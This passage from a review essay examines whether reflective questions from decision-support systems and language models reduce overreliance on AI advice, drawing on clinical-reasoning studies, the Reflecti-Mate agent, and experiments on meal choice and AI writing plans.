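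Designers could give the reflection machine that knowledge, but it would then be close to a second DSS and would make its own errors. Haselager and colleagues warn against building another "black box", a system whose workings nobody can follow, and point out that its designers would share responsibility for the decision. They want a machine that has some medical knowledge but is still simple enough to understand. The case of the 40-year-old suggests that this balance will be hard to find, because the most valuable questions may need the most knowledge.

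### Changing the inputs

*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype for back pain. The researchers replicated a decision-support system that clinicians had used for several years and added five questions based on their ten question types. The screen shows how likely each of three treatments is to succeed, with a question underneath.

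| Type of question | Question | Information shown with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | "Is the patient's age of 47 years relevant to consider in this case?" | The patient is close to a threshold at 50, and age is correlated with the effect of surgery |
| Case information | "When was the specified surgery performed and at which location of the spine?" | Earlier operations reduce the effect of surgery by 15–25% |
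| Assumptions of the decision-maker | "How confident are you about your decision?" | The system predicts 59.92% for surgery, with a confidence of 42.58% |
| Assumptions of the decision-maker | "Does the prediction change your initial judgement? If so, why?" | None |
| Change interventions | "Is it possible to change the patient's expected recovery from 'no' (current) to 'yes'?" | The change would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23.40% to 46.32% |

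The designers wrote the wording of the questions in advance, and the software fills in the details of the case. The fourth question needs no data. The clinicians who saw the prototype did not expect the questions to help them much.

The last question takes the most computing. The clinician picks a treatment from a menu and chooses whether to look for a higher or lower predicted effectiveness. The software changes the patient's details, a technique called feature perturbation, and calculates a new prediction for every possible combination of details. It then picks the combination that changes the prediction most with the smallest change to the inputs.

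In the example, the patient does not expect to recover, and the system predicts an effectiveness of 23.40% for surgery. Changing that one answer to "yes" raises the figure to 46.32%, a gain of 22.92 percentage points. The software puts the change into the question and the gain into the text beside it. The prototype shows the gain as "22.92%", which is easy to misread as a relative increase, although the predicted effectiveness has almost doubled.

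The search's two goals can conflict. If changing a second answer raised the prediction to 55%, the software would have to weigh the extra 8.68 points against the extra change. Fischer and colleagues don't explain how the prototype does this, though it would determine which question the clinician sees. Trying every combination is also practical only for small models, since ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion.

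A bigger problem is that a change that raises the model's prediction may not help the patient. The model has learned that patients who expect to recover tend to do better after back surgery. Optimism may help them, perhaps because they work harder at their exercises. But they may also be optimistic because their condition is milder, in which case persuading a pessimistic patient to feel hopeful would raise the prediction without improving their back. A better question would be "Why does this patient not expect to recover?", because it doesn't imply that feeling hopeful would help, which the data can't establish.

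The method is also poorly suited to catching overreliance. A clinician who accepts advice without thinking is unlikely to open a menu and explore a different treatment. The search also looks for a way to change the prediction rather than checking whether the current one is wrong. The question about an earlier operation tests the advice better, since the answer may show that the system has given the operation too much weight.

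### Having a language model write the question

Questions written in advance suit only the system they were written for. To make the method more flexible, Fischer and colleagues also have a language model write questions based on how much each feature contributed to the system's prediction. They calculate these contributions with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain the predictions of any model.

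LIME approximates a complex model with a simple formula that holds only for cases close to the one in question. For the caterer's loan, it would invent many applicants who differ slightly from the caterer and use the bank's model to predict the risk for each. It would then fit a formula to these predictions, giving more weight to the applicants most like the caterer. The formula adds up a contribution from each input, and *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) explains that its coefficients serve as the feature contributions.

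LIME is popular, but designers must choose which version to use and how many invented cases to generate. These choices can change which input the question is about. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reports that practitioners often struggle to identify the most suitable version, and the original LIME paper left open how many invented cases are enough.

The software then puts the results into a prompt for the language model. In Fischer and colleagues' example, the prompt contains the treatment most likely to work, the features for and against it, and a request for a concise question about why the clinician would choose it despite the reasons against. One resulting question was why the clinician would prefer conservative care (treatment without surgery), given the patient's expectations of recovery, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions.

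This is much easier to read than a list of numbers, but the question directs attention to the features against a prediction, which the system has already taken into account. In the loan example, the main point against refusal is six years without a missed payment, so the prompt would produce something like "Why would you refuse this loan despite six years of reliable payments?" The officer might well reconsider, but the question wouldn't help them discover that the income figure is out of date, because that figure counts in favour of refusal. Fischer and colleagues also suggest asking whether the most important feature is relevant, which would point the officer to the income.

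Fischer and colleagues also found that a small number of the questions mentioned variables that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. The language model had presumably picked these up from medical texts in its training. To fix this, they propose retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents, such as clinical guidelines, and adds them to the prompt.

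A simpler fix would be to reject any question that mentions something outside the data, but this would also remove useful questions about information the system lacks. For example, a low haemoglobin level might be a good reason to postpone an operation, but the language model has no specific basis for raising it for this patient. Retrieval could provide one by finding a guideline that recommends checking haemoglobin before surgery, though Fischer and colleagues have not yet shown that this works.

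Fischer and colleagues now use language models to generate the questions, but in their 2025 taxonomy they advised against this because the questions might be leading, or irrelevant and unreliable. The haemoglobin questions show that the worry about irrelevance was justified. Better language models will probably make fewer such mistakes, and basing the question on an explanation of the case also helps.

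Leading questions are harder to prevent because they come from the instructions. A prompt that always requests reasons against the advice casts doubt on good and bad advice alike, as does the template "Does *y* follow from *x*?" A better model won't fix this, because it will only follow the prompt more skilfully. Such a prompt may be acceptable if the advice is often wrong, but if the advice is right nine times out of ten, most of the doubts will be misplaced.

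Developers of educational software use a second step to improve generated questions. In *Reflecting in the Reflection* (2026), one language model drafts a reflection question for students, and another asks Socratic questions about it. The first model revises the draft, and the teacher receives the result after several rounds. In the writing tutor from *Thinking Is Not Writing*, several generators draft questions, each from a different analysis of the essay, and a separate judge chooses among the questions. After relevance, the judge's main criterion is that the student can answer without outside research.

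A judge could also filter out irrelevant questions in medicine or lending, but it would have to drop the requirement that people can answer the questions at their desks. Students need that requirement, but a doctor about to accept wrong advice may need a question that sends them to find new information. The best question in the loan example requires the officer to contact the caterer, and the best one for the man with stenosis requires a scan.

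### Conversations without a prediction model

All the methods for checking a DSS need a structured case, and most also need a model whose predictions the software can examine. When someone asks a chatbot whether to have back surgery, neither is available. They describe the problem in their own words, so the software has no fixed list of inputs to vary. Fischer and colleagues say it is still unclear how to produce relevant questions in this situation. Their workshop poster, *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (Fischer et al., 2026), asks how medical chatbots and the AI overviews in search engines could do so.

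A system can produce a question by examining what the person has said. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built a conversational agent for people facing major personal decisions, such as whether to move abroad or have a child. The person first writes down their thoughts without help. A language model then sorts these into internal thoughts (such as feelings and values), external thoughts (such as money and other people's needs), experiential thoughts (which draw on the past) and other thoughts. It also counts elaborations, the reasons and details attached to each thought.

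The agent gives each category a score equal to its number of thoughts plus its number of elaborations. Suppose someone considering a job abroad writes three thoughts about their feelings, with four elaborations between them, and one about the salary, with one elaboration. The internal score is 7, the external score is 2 and the experiential score is 0.

The agent now either broadens the person's thinking or deepens it, choosing between them with a preset probability. To broaden it, the agent asks a question that the researchers wrote in advance for the category with the lowest score, such as one about past experiences related to the decision. To deepen it, the agent compares the average depth of the categories, which is the score divided by the number of thoughts. The average is about 2.3 for feelings and 2 for external matters, so the agent would ask for more about the salary. A language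 model writes this follow-up under instructions to quote the person's words, stay neutral and introduce no new viewpoint. The agent updates the scores after every answer and tends to drop thoughts that the person has little more to say about.

The instructions directly address leading questions, but nobody measured how well the language model followed them. The agent's choice of topic may also steer the user, since it assumes that a neglected category deserves more attention. But someone deciding whether they can afford a house, for example, may be right to think mostly about money.

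Tarvirdians and colleagues tested the agent with 128 people who were facing such a decision. Half used Reflecti-Mate and half used an agent with the same language model and similar goals, but without the scores. The researchers counted words associated with cognitive, emotional and intuitive thinking. The other agent's users wrote mainly in cognitive terms, while Reflecti-Mate users used fewer cognitive words and more emotional and intuitive ones. Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the other agent's users. The two agents helped people elaborate on their thoughts about equally well.

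The study's design accounts for part of the difference in language. The study counted emotional words and treated past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, and people naturally use more of both when they answer Reflecti-Mate's prepared questions about emotions and past experiences. The study also ended before anyone made a decision, and the agent gave no advice that could be wrong. The results show that an agent can change what people write about, but they provide no evidence about the quality of people's decisions or about overreliance.

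The second study, *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), questioned the agent's central assumption. Before each change of topic, the agent paused and told the person which kind of thought had dominated. It asked whether they recognised the pattern, why they thought it had arisen, and what they wanted to explore next. The 62 participants went through 232 of these pauses, and the researchers sorted their explanations into nine kinds. The most common was that the person had deliberately prioritised one aspect (27.6%). Other explanations included a personal tendency, an emotion or the nature of the decision. In one group of 19 pauses where the agent had detected much the same pattern, people gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation.

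Participants chose the topic that the agent would have chosen in 45.3% of the pauses. When they continued the conversation, they moved away from the dominant kind of thought 74.4% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if they had chosen at random among the three kinds. Tarvirdians and colleagues think that pointing out the pattern encouraged people to broaden their thinking, but they had no comparison group that continued without the pauses. They also did not test whether asking for the reason led to a better conversation.

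The finding that one pattern can have many causes is more convincing, and it also matters for decision support. Haselager and colleagues suggest that a reflection machine could take into account how long a doctor thought before deciding. But a doctor who accepts advice within seconds may be inattentive, or may have seen many similar patients and recognised at once that the advice was right.

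## Does reflection improve decisions made without a machine?

Most of the evidence behind reflective questions comes from doctors and medical students who diagnosed written cases without a machine. Fischer and colleagues rely on it when they write that stimulating reflection has proved more effective than checklists or feedback. The experiments show a benefit, but mainly in difficult cases and for people who already know enough to solve them.

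### Structured reflection, step by step

Many of these experiments used deliberate reflection, a procedure that Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe after 15 years of research on it. The doctor reads the case, writes down a first diagnosis, and then:

1. lists the findings that support this diagnosis
2. lists the findings that speak against it
3. lists the findings that should be present if it were correct, but are not
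4. names an alternative diagnosis and repeats the first three steps for it, and for any further alternatives
5. ranks the diagnoses by likelihood and chooses one.

One of their examples is a 48-year-old man who suddenly began to cough and struggle for breath while climbing the stairs. He had had two similar attacks in the previous month, both during physical work, and felt well in between. He had smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years. A fourth-year medical student analysed the case, and the table below gives part of the result.

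| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but missing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, attacks after exercise, symptoms that go away | Age when it began, no allergies, no asthma in the family | Use of extra muscles to breathe, slow breathing out | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | Breathlessness, chest tightness | Normal X-ray, normal breathing rate | Coughing up blood, a risk factor such as long immobility | 2 |
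| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Long-time smoker, middle-aged | Cough and breathlessness only in attacks | Phlegm, a persistent cough | 3 |

A doctor who looked only for supporting evidence might settle on the third diagnosis because of the years of smoking. The lack of a cough counts against that diagnosis, but people easily overlook absent symptoms.

The reflection machine that Haselager and colleagues planned for back pain would look for similar things but ask about only one at a time. Deliberate reflection makes the doctor fill in the whole table. In an early experiment, participants needed two hours for 16 written cases, although they used deliberate reflection for only half of them. These studies therefore test a much more demanding intervention than a question on a screen.

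### Hard cases and easy ones

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) asked 42 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) in Brazil to diagnose some cases by pattern recognition and others by reflection. Overall, reflection made no significant difference to accuracy. It improved accuracy on complex cases but not on simple ones, and this contrast only just reached statistical significance.

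A later experiment compared residents with medical students. According to Mamede and Schmidt, reflection improved the residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35% and again made no difference on simple ones. The students benefited on simple cases, but on complex cases they did worse when they reflected than when they gave their first impression. Mamede and Schmidt conclude that reflection helps when a problem is hard for the person but still within their knowledge. This makes sense, but the designer of a reflection machine would then have the difficult task of knowing how hard each case is for each user.

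### Repairing a biased diagnosis

*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) reports the experiment closest to the theory behind reflective questions. Availability bias is the tendency to think something likely because it comes easily to mind. For example, a doctor who has just seen one disease is more inclined to diagnose it in the next patient. In the experiment, 36 medical residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different cause, and diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The scores below are out of 4.

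| | Cases unlike the earlier ones | Similar cases, quick diagnosis | Similar cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the similar cases, as expected from availability bias, and reflection recovered most of the loss. The first-year residents did better on the similar cases, so they had no such bias to correct, yet reflection raised their score too. Even after reflecting, each group was still wrong in over 40% of these cases.

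Another experiment produced the bias with a Wikipedia article. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read about one of two diseases and diagnosed eight cases six hours later. Their accuracy was 0.56 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases resembling the other one. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection raised the lower figure to about the level of unbiased residents. They describe similar improvements when a striking but irrelevant symptom or a patient's rude behaviour had misled the doctor.

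Availability bias appears less reliably than these results suggest. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) applied the 2010 study's method to 117 residents, more than three times as many, and found no significant availability bias. Correct diagnoses also took less time than incorrect ones, 115 seconds against 129. This is a reason to doubt that slowing everyone down would help, though it doesn't show that speed improves accuracy, since people are quick when they recognise a disease.

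A more serious problem with the 2010 study is that the same residents diagnosed the same four cases twice, and nobody took a second look without the structured steps, so the improvement may have come from reading the cases again. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that, in one study, having people go through a case a second time helped as much as deliberate reflection. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) found that physicians' accuracy on difficult cases rose after reflection regardless of which evidence they had searched for.

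If this holds for reflective questions, their exact topic matters less than Fischer and colleagues' ten types imply, and any question that makes a doctor reopen the patient's record might work. That would help designers, who often can't know which topic to choose.

One experiment comes much closer to machine advice, because residents saw another doctor's diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong. The study, summarised in the review *From Classroom to Clinic* (2025), gave 79 third-year residents written cases with a referral diagnosis. Residents confirmed the misleading diagnosis in 25.9% of cases without reflection and 17.6% with it. When the referral pointed to the right diagnosis, reflection raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%. This is the most encouraging result in the medical literature, because a remedy for overreliance should help people both reject bad advice and use good advice. However,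 it is only one study, and people may treat a colleague's opinion differently from a computer's.

### What the reviews show

Fischer and colleagues cite two systematic reviews for their claim that reflection works best. One of them, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016), covers 28 studies with 2,732 participants. All five studies of guided reflection found some benefit, though one found it only in complex cases. Results for checklists were mixed, courses on reasoning did not improve diagnoses, and five of the seven studies that simply told people how to reason found no difference.

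Overlapping research teams conducted four of the five successful studies, so the results are less independent than they look. The comparison group often gave a quick first impression, so the extra time spent reflecting could explain part of the benefit. Many of the 28 reports gave few details of how participants were assigned to groups, and only four included effect sizes. Most participants were students or residents, and only one study, of a checklist, took place during actual hospital work.

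*Interventions to Improve Diagnostic Decision Making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) included 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals. Its pooled effect size for reflection was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.52. If this is in standard deviations, as is usual, the average person who reflected did better than about 65% of those who did not, a worthwhile but modest gain.

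Neither review shows that reflection works better than the alternatives. Lambe and colleagues called it the most consistently successful approach, but they did not pool the results or compare the size of the benefits. Prakash and colleagues could calculate an effect only for reflection, because the other studies had too many methodological problems, and they describe the effectiveness of other strategies as unknown. The reviews therefore show that reflection is the best-supported approach, but they do not support Fischer and colleagues' claim that it is the most effective.

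A newer meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022), reported more modest results. It covered 26 studies of tools that doctors could use on the job, which are closer to a reflection machine, and estimated that such tools can lead to small improvements in diagnostic accuracy.

### Teaching people to catch their own biases

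If hasty thinking causes errors, teaching doctors to notice it should prevent some of them. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this with 191 senior medical students at McMaster University in Canada. Of these, 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing (finding one problem and not looking for a second) and how to counter them. The other 46 had the time for private study.

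More than three weeks later, all the students took an exam that contained six test cases. Two had a second diagnosis to find, two tempted students to look for a second diagnosis that did not exist, and two had an uncommon cause that resembled a common one. The seminar made no significant difference to any of them:

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a real second diagnosis | 52% | 48% |
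| Reported a second diagnosis that did not exist | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

The students in both groups were at least as likely to report a second problem when there was none as to search for one when it existed. They couldn't tell which cases needed a longer search, but they weren't too hasty in general. People have much the same difficulty telling right machine advice from wrong.

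The researchers did not randomise the students in this trial, and the control group was small, so the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was 20 percentage points or more. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that students already reason slowly and deliberately because they lack the experience to recognise diseases on sight, so training against hasty thinking may have had little to correct.

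This result provides little evidence about reflective questions, because the seminar took place weeks before the decisions, while a reflective prompt comes during them. Lambe and colleagues found a similar difference in their review, where teaching people a strategy had no effect but telling them to use a specific one on the case in front of them showed some benefit. The seminar's failure is instead evidence against training as a remedy for overreliance, much like the result of the Pakistani trial.

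### A second look that changes little

Researchers in Hamilton, Canada, tested an instruction closer to a reflective question. They gave 47 medical residents 20 minutes to diagnose 16 cases, then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis carefully before confirming or changing it. The residents chose how to do this, and half could read the full case again.

The residents changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%), and the number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 (41%) to 322 (43%). They mostly revised diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, and the average score of the revised diagnoses rose from 0.64 to 0.90 out of 2. But most errors remained. Residents who could see the full case again changed more diagnoses but did not become more accurate.

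Residents spent an average of 97 seconds reading each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. This is hardly deliberate reflection, and defenders of reflection can fairly say that the experiment tested an invitation to reflect, which most residents declined. But the invitation closely resembles the "Are you sure?" of the first reflection machine prototype, and a busy doctor would probably treat that question the same way. The result is good evidence against asking general questions, but weaker evidence against asking specific ones.

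Evidence from a medical exam is somewhat more favorable. Residents changed 12% of their answers to 80 diagnosis questions, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as one from right to wrong. But the exam was multiple choice, so the correct diagnosis was always among the options. The residents also chose which answers to revisit, presumably ones they already doubted, whereas people who overrely on a machine often have no such doubt.

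### When reflection makes things worse

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, looked for a shorter version of structured reflection. They randomly assigned 186 Irish students to three groups and gave every group the same four cases. One group gave a first impression. The other two wrote a first diagnosis, listed alternatives (two in one group, six in the other) with the evidence for and against them, and then made a final choice.

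The first-impression group was right in 47% of cases. The final choices were right in 42% of cases with two alternatives and 41% with six, which is not a significant difference. Students who reflected changed their minds in 70 cases, correcting an error in 30 and abandoning a correct diagnosis in 40.

The students' lists included the right answer in 70% of cases with two alternatives and 72% with six. In more than a quarter of cases, they wrote down the right answer but chose something else. Similarly, asking a doctor about alternatives to a system's recommendation may well bring the right diagnosis to mind, but the doctor still has to recognise it as right.

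A larger experiment by Ilgen and colleagues, with almost 400 clinicians, found no benefit either. Participants listed the three most likely diagnoses and then wrote down which features supported each one and which features it did not explain. Mamede and Schmidt reply that this reverses the proper order. In deliberate reflection, people start with one diagnosis and think of alternatives as they find evidence that doesn't fit. If they must name all the candidates first, they have little chance to think of a new one from the evidence.

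This may be right, but if such a small change to the instructions removes the benefit, the success of deliberate reflection is weak support for a single on-screen question, which differs far more from deliberate reflection. The reply is also hard to reconcile with *Think Twice*, where it made no difference which evidence people looked for. If the content of reflection is unimportant, it is hard to see why the order of its steps would be decisive.

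In their reply, Mamede and Schmidt observe that instructions to be more analytical fail, and sometimes even reduce accuracy, when people receive them before reaching a diagnosis. People seem to need a view of their own to examine. A reflection machine that shows its recommendation at once gives them the machine's view to examine instead.

### Questions cannot replace missing knowledge

Some critics attribute all these null results to gaps in knowledge, which reflection can't fill. A doctor who has never learned about spinal stenosis won't discover it by thinking harder about a patient's leg pain. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, argues that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*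 (2020) reaches much the same conclusion about courses on how to reason.

Mamede's own research supports part of this argument. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, 2020), 91 Brazilian residents compared diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea and received feedback on their diagnoses. A week later, the researchers tried to bias all of them towards a particular disease. Residents who had not practised with the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely to give the biased diagnosis as those who had. Knowing how similar diseases differ protected the residents who had practised, even though the exercise included no general lesson about bias.

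The objection is strong, but missing knowledge doesn't explain every error. Lambe and colleagues cite studies of mistakes in internal medicine that attribute most of them to poor use of the available information and relatively few to ignorance. Such judgements about causes are unreliable, because an expert who knows the correct diagnosis can easily think that the doctor should have seen it. But the Irish students also failed in many cases where they had written down the right answer themselves. One could say that they lacked the knowledge to weigh the evidence, but the objection then becomes hard to refute, because any mistake would count as a gap in knowledge.

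Mamede and Schmidt largely accept that reflection depends on knowledge, and suggest that it activates what a person already knows. In one of the studies they describe, students who had diagnosed cases of jaundice through reflection later recalled more correct facts about the diseases than students who had only listed possible diagnoses. On this view, reflection can help a doctor who didn't think of stenosis only if the doctor already knows about it.

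A question can also convey knowledge. Asking whether anyone has checked a child for bruises tells the doctor that abuse is a possibility, whereas "Are you sure?" adds no such information. Mamede and Schmidt report that checklists help when they address the content of a diagnosis but have little effect when they address the reasoning process. In another study, students learned more from reflection when the researchers told them which diagnoses to consider. Both findings support asking specific questions rather than general ones. However, a machine needs a good deal of medical knowledge to ask such questions, which is the problem Haselager and colleagues encountered.

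The medical experiments also provide little evidence on whether questions help by prompting people to look for new information, because nearly all of them used written cases that contained everything needed for the right diagnosis. The best questions for the caterer and the man with stenosis would have prompted such a search.

### Considering the opposite

In a 1984 paper, the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston tested two simple instructions on people with firm views on the death penalty, who tend to find research more convincing when it supports their side. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first.

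Medical studies show a similar pattern. In two experiments that Lambe and colleagues review, residents who had to consider alternative diagnoses were more accurate than those who gave a first impression or received no special instruction. In another, warning doctors that the case might contain a misleading detail did not help, but they improved when they had to reconsider the diagnosis with that detail removed. People apparently gain more from a concrete mental task than from advice to be careful. A reflective question should therefore set a specific task, such as judging whether the loan would still look risky without last year's income.

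The instruction could also backfire. If people struggle to think of alternatives, they may conclude that there are no good ones and become more confident in their first answer. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly looked for this effect by asking one group of students for six alternatives, and found no rise in confidence. However, the students came up with only three on average, so they seem to have avoided the struggle by stopping early.

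### Socratic questioning in the classroom

The educational evidence is further removed from the problem of overreliance. Fischer and colleagues cite two studies for the claim that Socratic questioning increases students' critical thinking. In one, by Ho, Chen and Li (2023), healthcare students in a biochemistry laboratory course answered written critical-thinking questions with guidance from a teacher, who scored their answers against standards developed by Paul and Elder. Students can raise their scores on such a measure by learning what kind of answer the teacher wants. Fischer and colleagues also cite a study that used Socratic questioning to improve nursing students' moral reasoning.

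These are reasonable goals for a course, but none is a decision that can turn out to be right or wrong. The students also had a teacher and many opportunities to practise. The studies make it plausible that a term of good questions can teach people to reason, but reflection machines depend on a different claim.

### Did people actually think harder?

Reflective questions are meant to improve decisions by increasing cognitive engagement, but most of the medical experiments measured only the decision. The researchers inferred from higher accuracy that people had thought more carefully, although a second reading of the case could have had the same effect. They also could not tell, when accuracy did not rise, whether people had failed to reflect or had reflected without success.

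The few studies of the thinking itself have had mixed results. In a study that Mamede and Schmidt describe, students diagnosed two cases of jaundice, either through reflection or by listing possible diagnoses, and then read a 1,200-word text on the subject. Those who had reflected spent longer on the text and remembered 40% more of it. This is fairly direct evidence of greater engagement with the text, but not of greater engagement with the diagnosis itself.

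The effect may not carry over to new cases. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (2022) examined whether general-practice residents who had learned deliberate reflection, by studying worked examples and teaching it to a fictitious peer on video, would then use it on their own. On later cases, they did not report more contradictory findings, spend more time, put in more mental effort or diagnose more accurately. If reflection does not become a habit, a machine would have to keep displaying the reflective questions, and people may get tired of them.

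People can also feel that they are thinking better without making fewer mistakes, so user feedback alone can make an ineffective tool look successful. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a tool meant to slow doctors down and make them check their reasoning. Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2020) describes a trial, apparently this one, that found no measurable effect on bias, although participants thought their thinking had improved.

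The newest research does link careful reasoning to correct answers. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026), students who reached the right diagnosis had justified it better, made fewer reasoning errors and spent more time on the patient's history and examination. But a student who recognises the disease will also find the diagnosis easier to justify, so the link could come from knowledge rather than effort. Separating the two would require an experiment that both changes and measures how hard people think.

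## Do questions stop people accepting wrong advice?

Experiments so far have not shown that reflective questions stop people accepting wrong advice, but few could have, because most measured other outcomes, such as how well people reasoned or how much they learned. Only one reports how often people accepted wrong advice with and without reflective questions, and it found no significant difference between any kind of question and no question. It does suggest that some questions work better than others.

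All these experiments used questions that prompt people to reason. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes such questions from clarifying questions, which a chatbot asks to learn the user's preferences before it answers. A chatbot that asks how much someone wants to spend on a laptop may recommend a better one, but the question doesn't prompt the person to check the recommendation.

### Explanations reworded as questions

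*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reported the first test. In it, 204 people judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some received an AI system's causal explanations, and some received the same kind of information as questions. As in the earlier flu example, the rewording turned a claim into a "Does it follow?" question. Participants who received questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either other group.

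This is good evidence that a question can do more than an explanation with the same content, but the experiment could not test overreliance. The system was always right, so nobody could accept wrong advice, and anyone who agreed with the explanations would presumably have made few mistakes. If the questions changed how people relied on the system, they reduced underreliance by leading people to a correct conclusion that they had resisted when the system explained it.

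Leading wording may also explain part of the gain, since "Does it follow?" may prompt people to answer "no", which is correct when a statement is flawed. People may only have become more suspicious, in which case they would also reject more valid statements.

The task was also unusually well suited to questions, because a reader can find a logical flaw just by thinking about the statement. The loan officer in the earlier example would have needed more information to learn that the caterer's income had recovered.

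### Questions about which meal to choose

A system that is sometimes wrong provides a better test, and *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) used one. The study showed 108 online participants 20 pairs of meal photographs and asked which meal would keep blood sugar more stable in a person with type 2 diabetes. For each pair, participants answered alone, answered again after seeing the AI's choice, and then could revise that answer with the help of one of six aids. A separate group of 18 people used each aid. One group read an explanation, for example, and another saw how confident the system was. A third group read three questions from a language model instructed to ask how the parts of each meal "impact, control, or raise blood sugar levels". One such question might be "How could the white rice in Meal 1 raise blood sugar?"

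The AI chose correctly in 77.5% of cases. The table shows how often participants were right before and after they saw the AI's choice, with all six groups combined.

| First answer → answer after advice | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 109 | 1,131 |
| Right → wrong | 94 | 62 |
| Wrong → right | 19 | 200 |
| Wrong → wrong | 264 | 281 |

Participants chose between two meals, so whenever they disagreed with the advice, either their first answer or the advice was right. They switched to the advised meal in 94 of 203 disagreements (46%) when the advice was wrong and in 200 of 481 (42%) when it was right, so whether the advice was right made almost no difference to whether they took it. Their overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 65% to 68%, because most of the advice was right.

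So the questions had plenty of overreliance to correct. But these figures pool all the groups, and Chen and colleagues don't give separate figures for right and wrong advice in the group that read questions. They report only that the questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302). This is weak evidence that the questions were useless, because the researchers chose groups of 18 to detect large effects and could easily have missed a modest one.

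The paper's account of reliance doesn't settle the matter either, because it contradicts itself. In one passage, the questions significantly improved people's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In another, they made this ability worse, with a non-significant improvement in accuracy. The text also describes a significant fall in trust after the questions (p = 0.032), but the results table gives that figure for a different aid, a chart of past performance, and shows no significant fall for the questions (p = 0.100). Two sets of results seem to have been swapped, so this experiment isn't good evidence that questions reduce trust.

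The participants' comments are more informative. One found the system unreliable because it "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there clearly wasn't any. Another said that the imaginary pizza made them want to choose the other meal. The questions had accidentally revealed how the system had identified the food, which a person needs to know to catch an error. But someone who switches meals for this reason can also reject good advice, since a system can misidentify one food and still pick the better meal. Newer models would misidentify food much less often, so their questions would reveal less.

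Another difficulty is how the researchers decided which meal was right. They preferred a meal in which protein supplied 20–32% of the calories and fat 20–35%. If both meals or neither met this standard, they chose the one with the lower share of calories from carbohydrates. People can't read these percentages off a photograph, so a question that made them look at it again could not have corrected some of their errors.

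### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the idea, an experiment on AI assistants that show their planned steps before they write. The 214 online participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One had a faulty step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

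In the task with the faulty step, the user needed a report on customer reviews of a productivity app. Many reviews complained that notes failed to sync or that reminders disappeared, but the plan's fifth step was to emphasise the positive comments. The draft described a largely positive experience and dismissed the complaints as minor. It was fluent and full of genuine quotations, so someone who read only the draft could easily have approved it.

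Participants rated how close the plan and draft were to being ready, answered the questions for their group, and rated them again. They then wrote feedback for the AI, with the prospect of a bonus for good feedback. There were four groups:

- The assumptions group picked at least one step of the plan and answered a question such as "What assumptions underlie plan step 1?", followed by the text of the step. They could choose from suggested answers or write their own.
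- The what-if group answered "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and then "What happens if this step fails or changes?"
- The third group answered both sets of questions, starting with the one about assumptions.
- The control group only clicked a button to proceed.

The researchers counted overreliance when a participant accepted one of the three faulty plans or drafts, and underreliance when a participant rejected one of the two sound ones. They judged this from the written feedback, so participants had to identify the planted error, not just express vague dissatisfaction. This is stricter and more useful than a trust rating.

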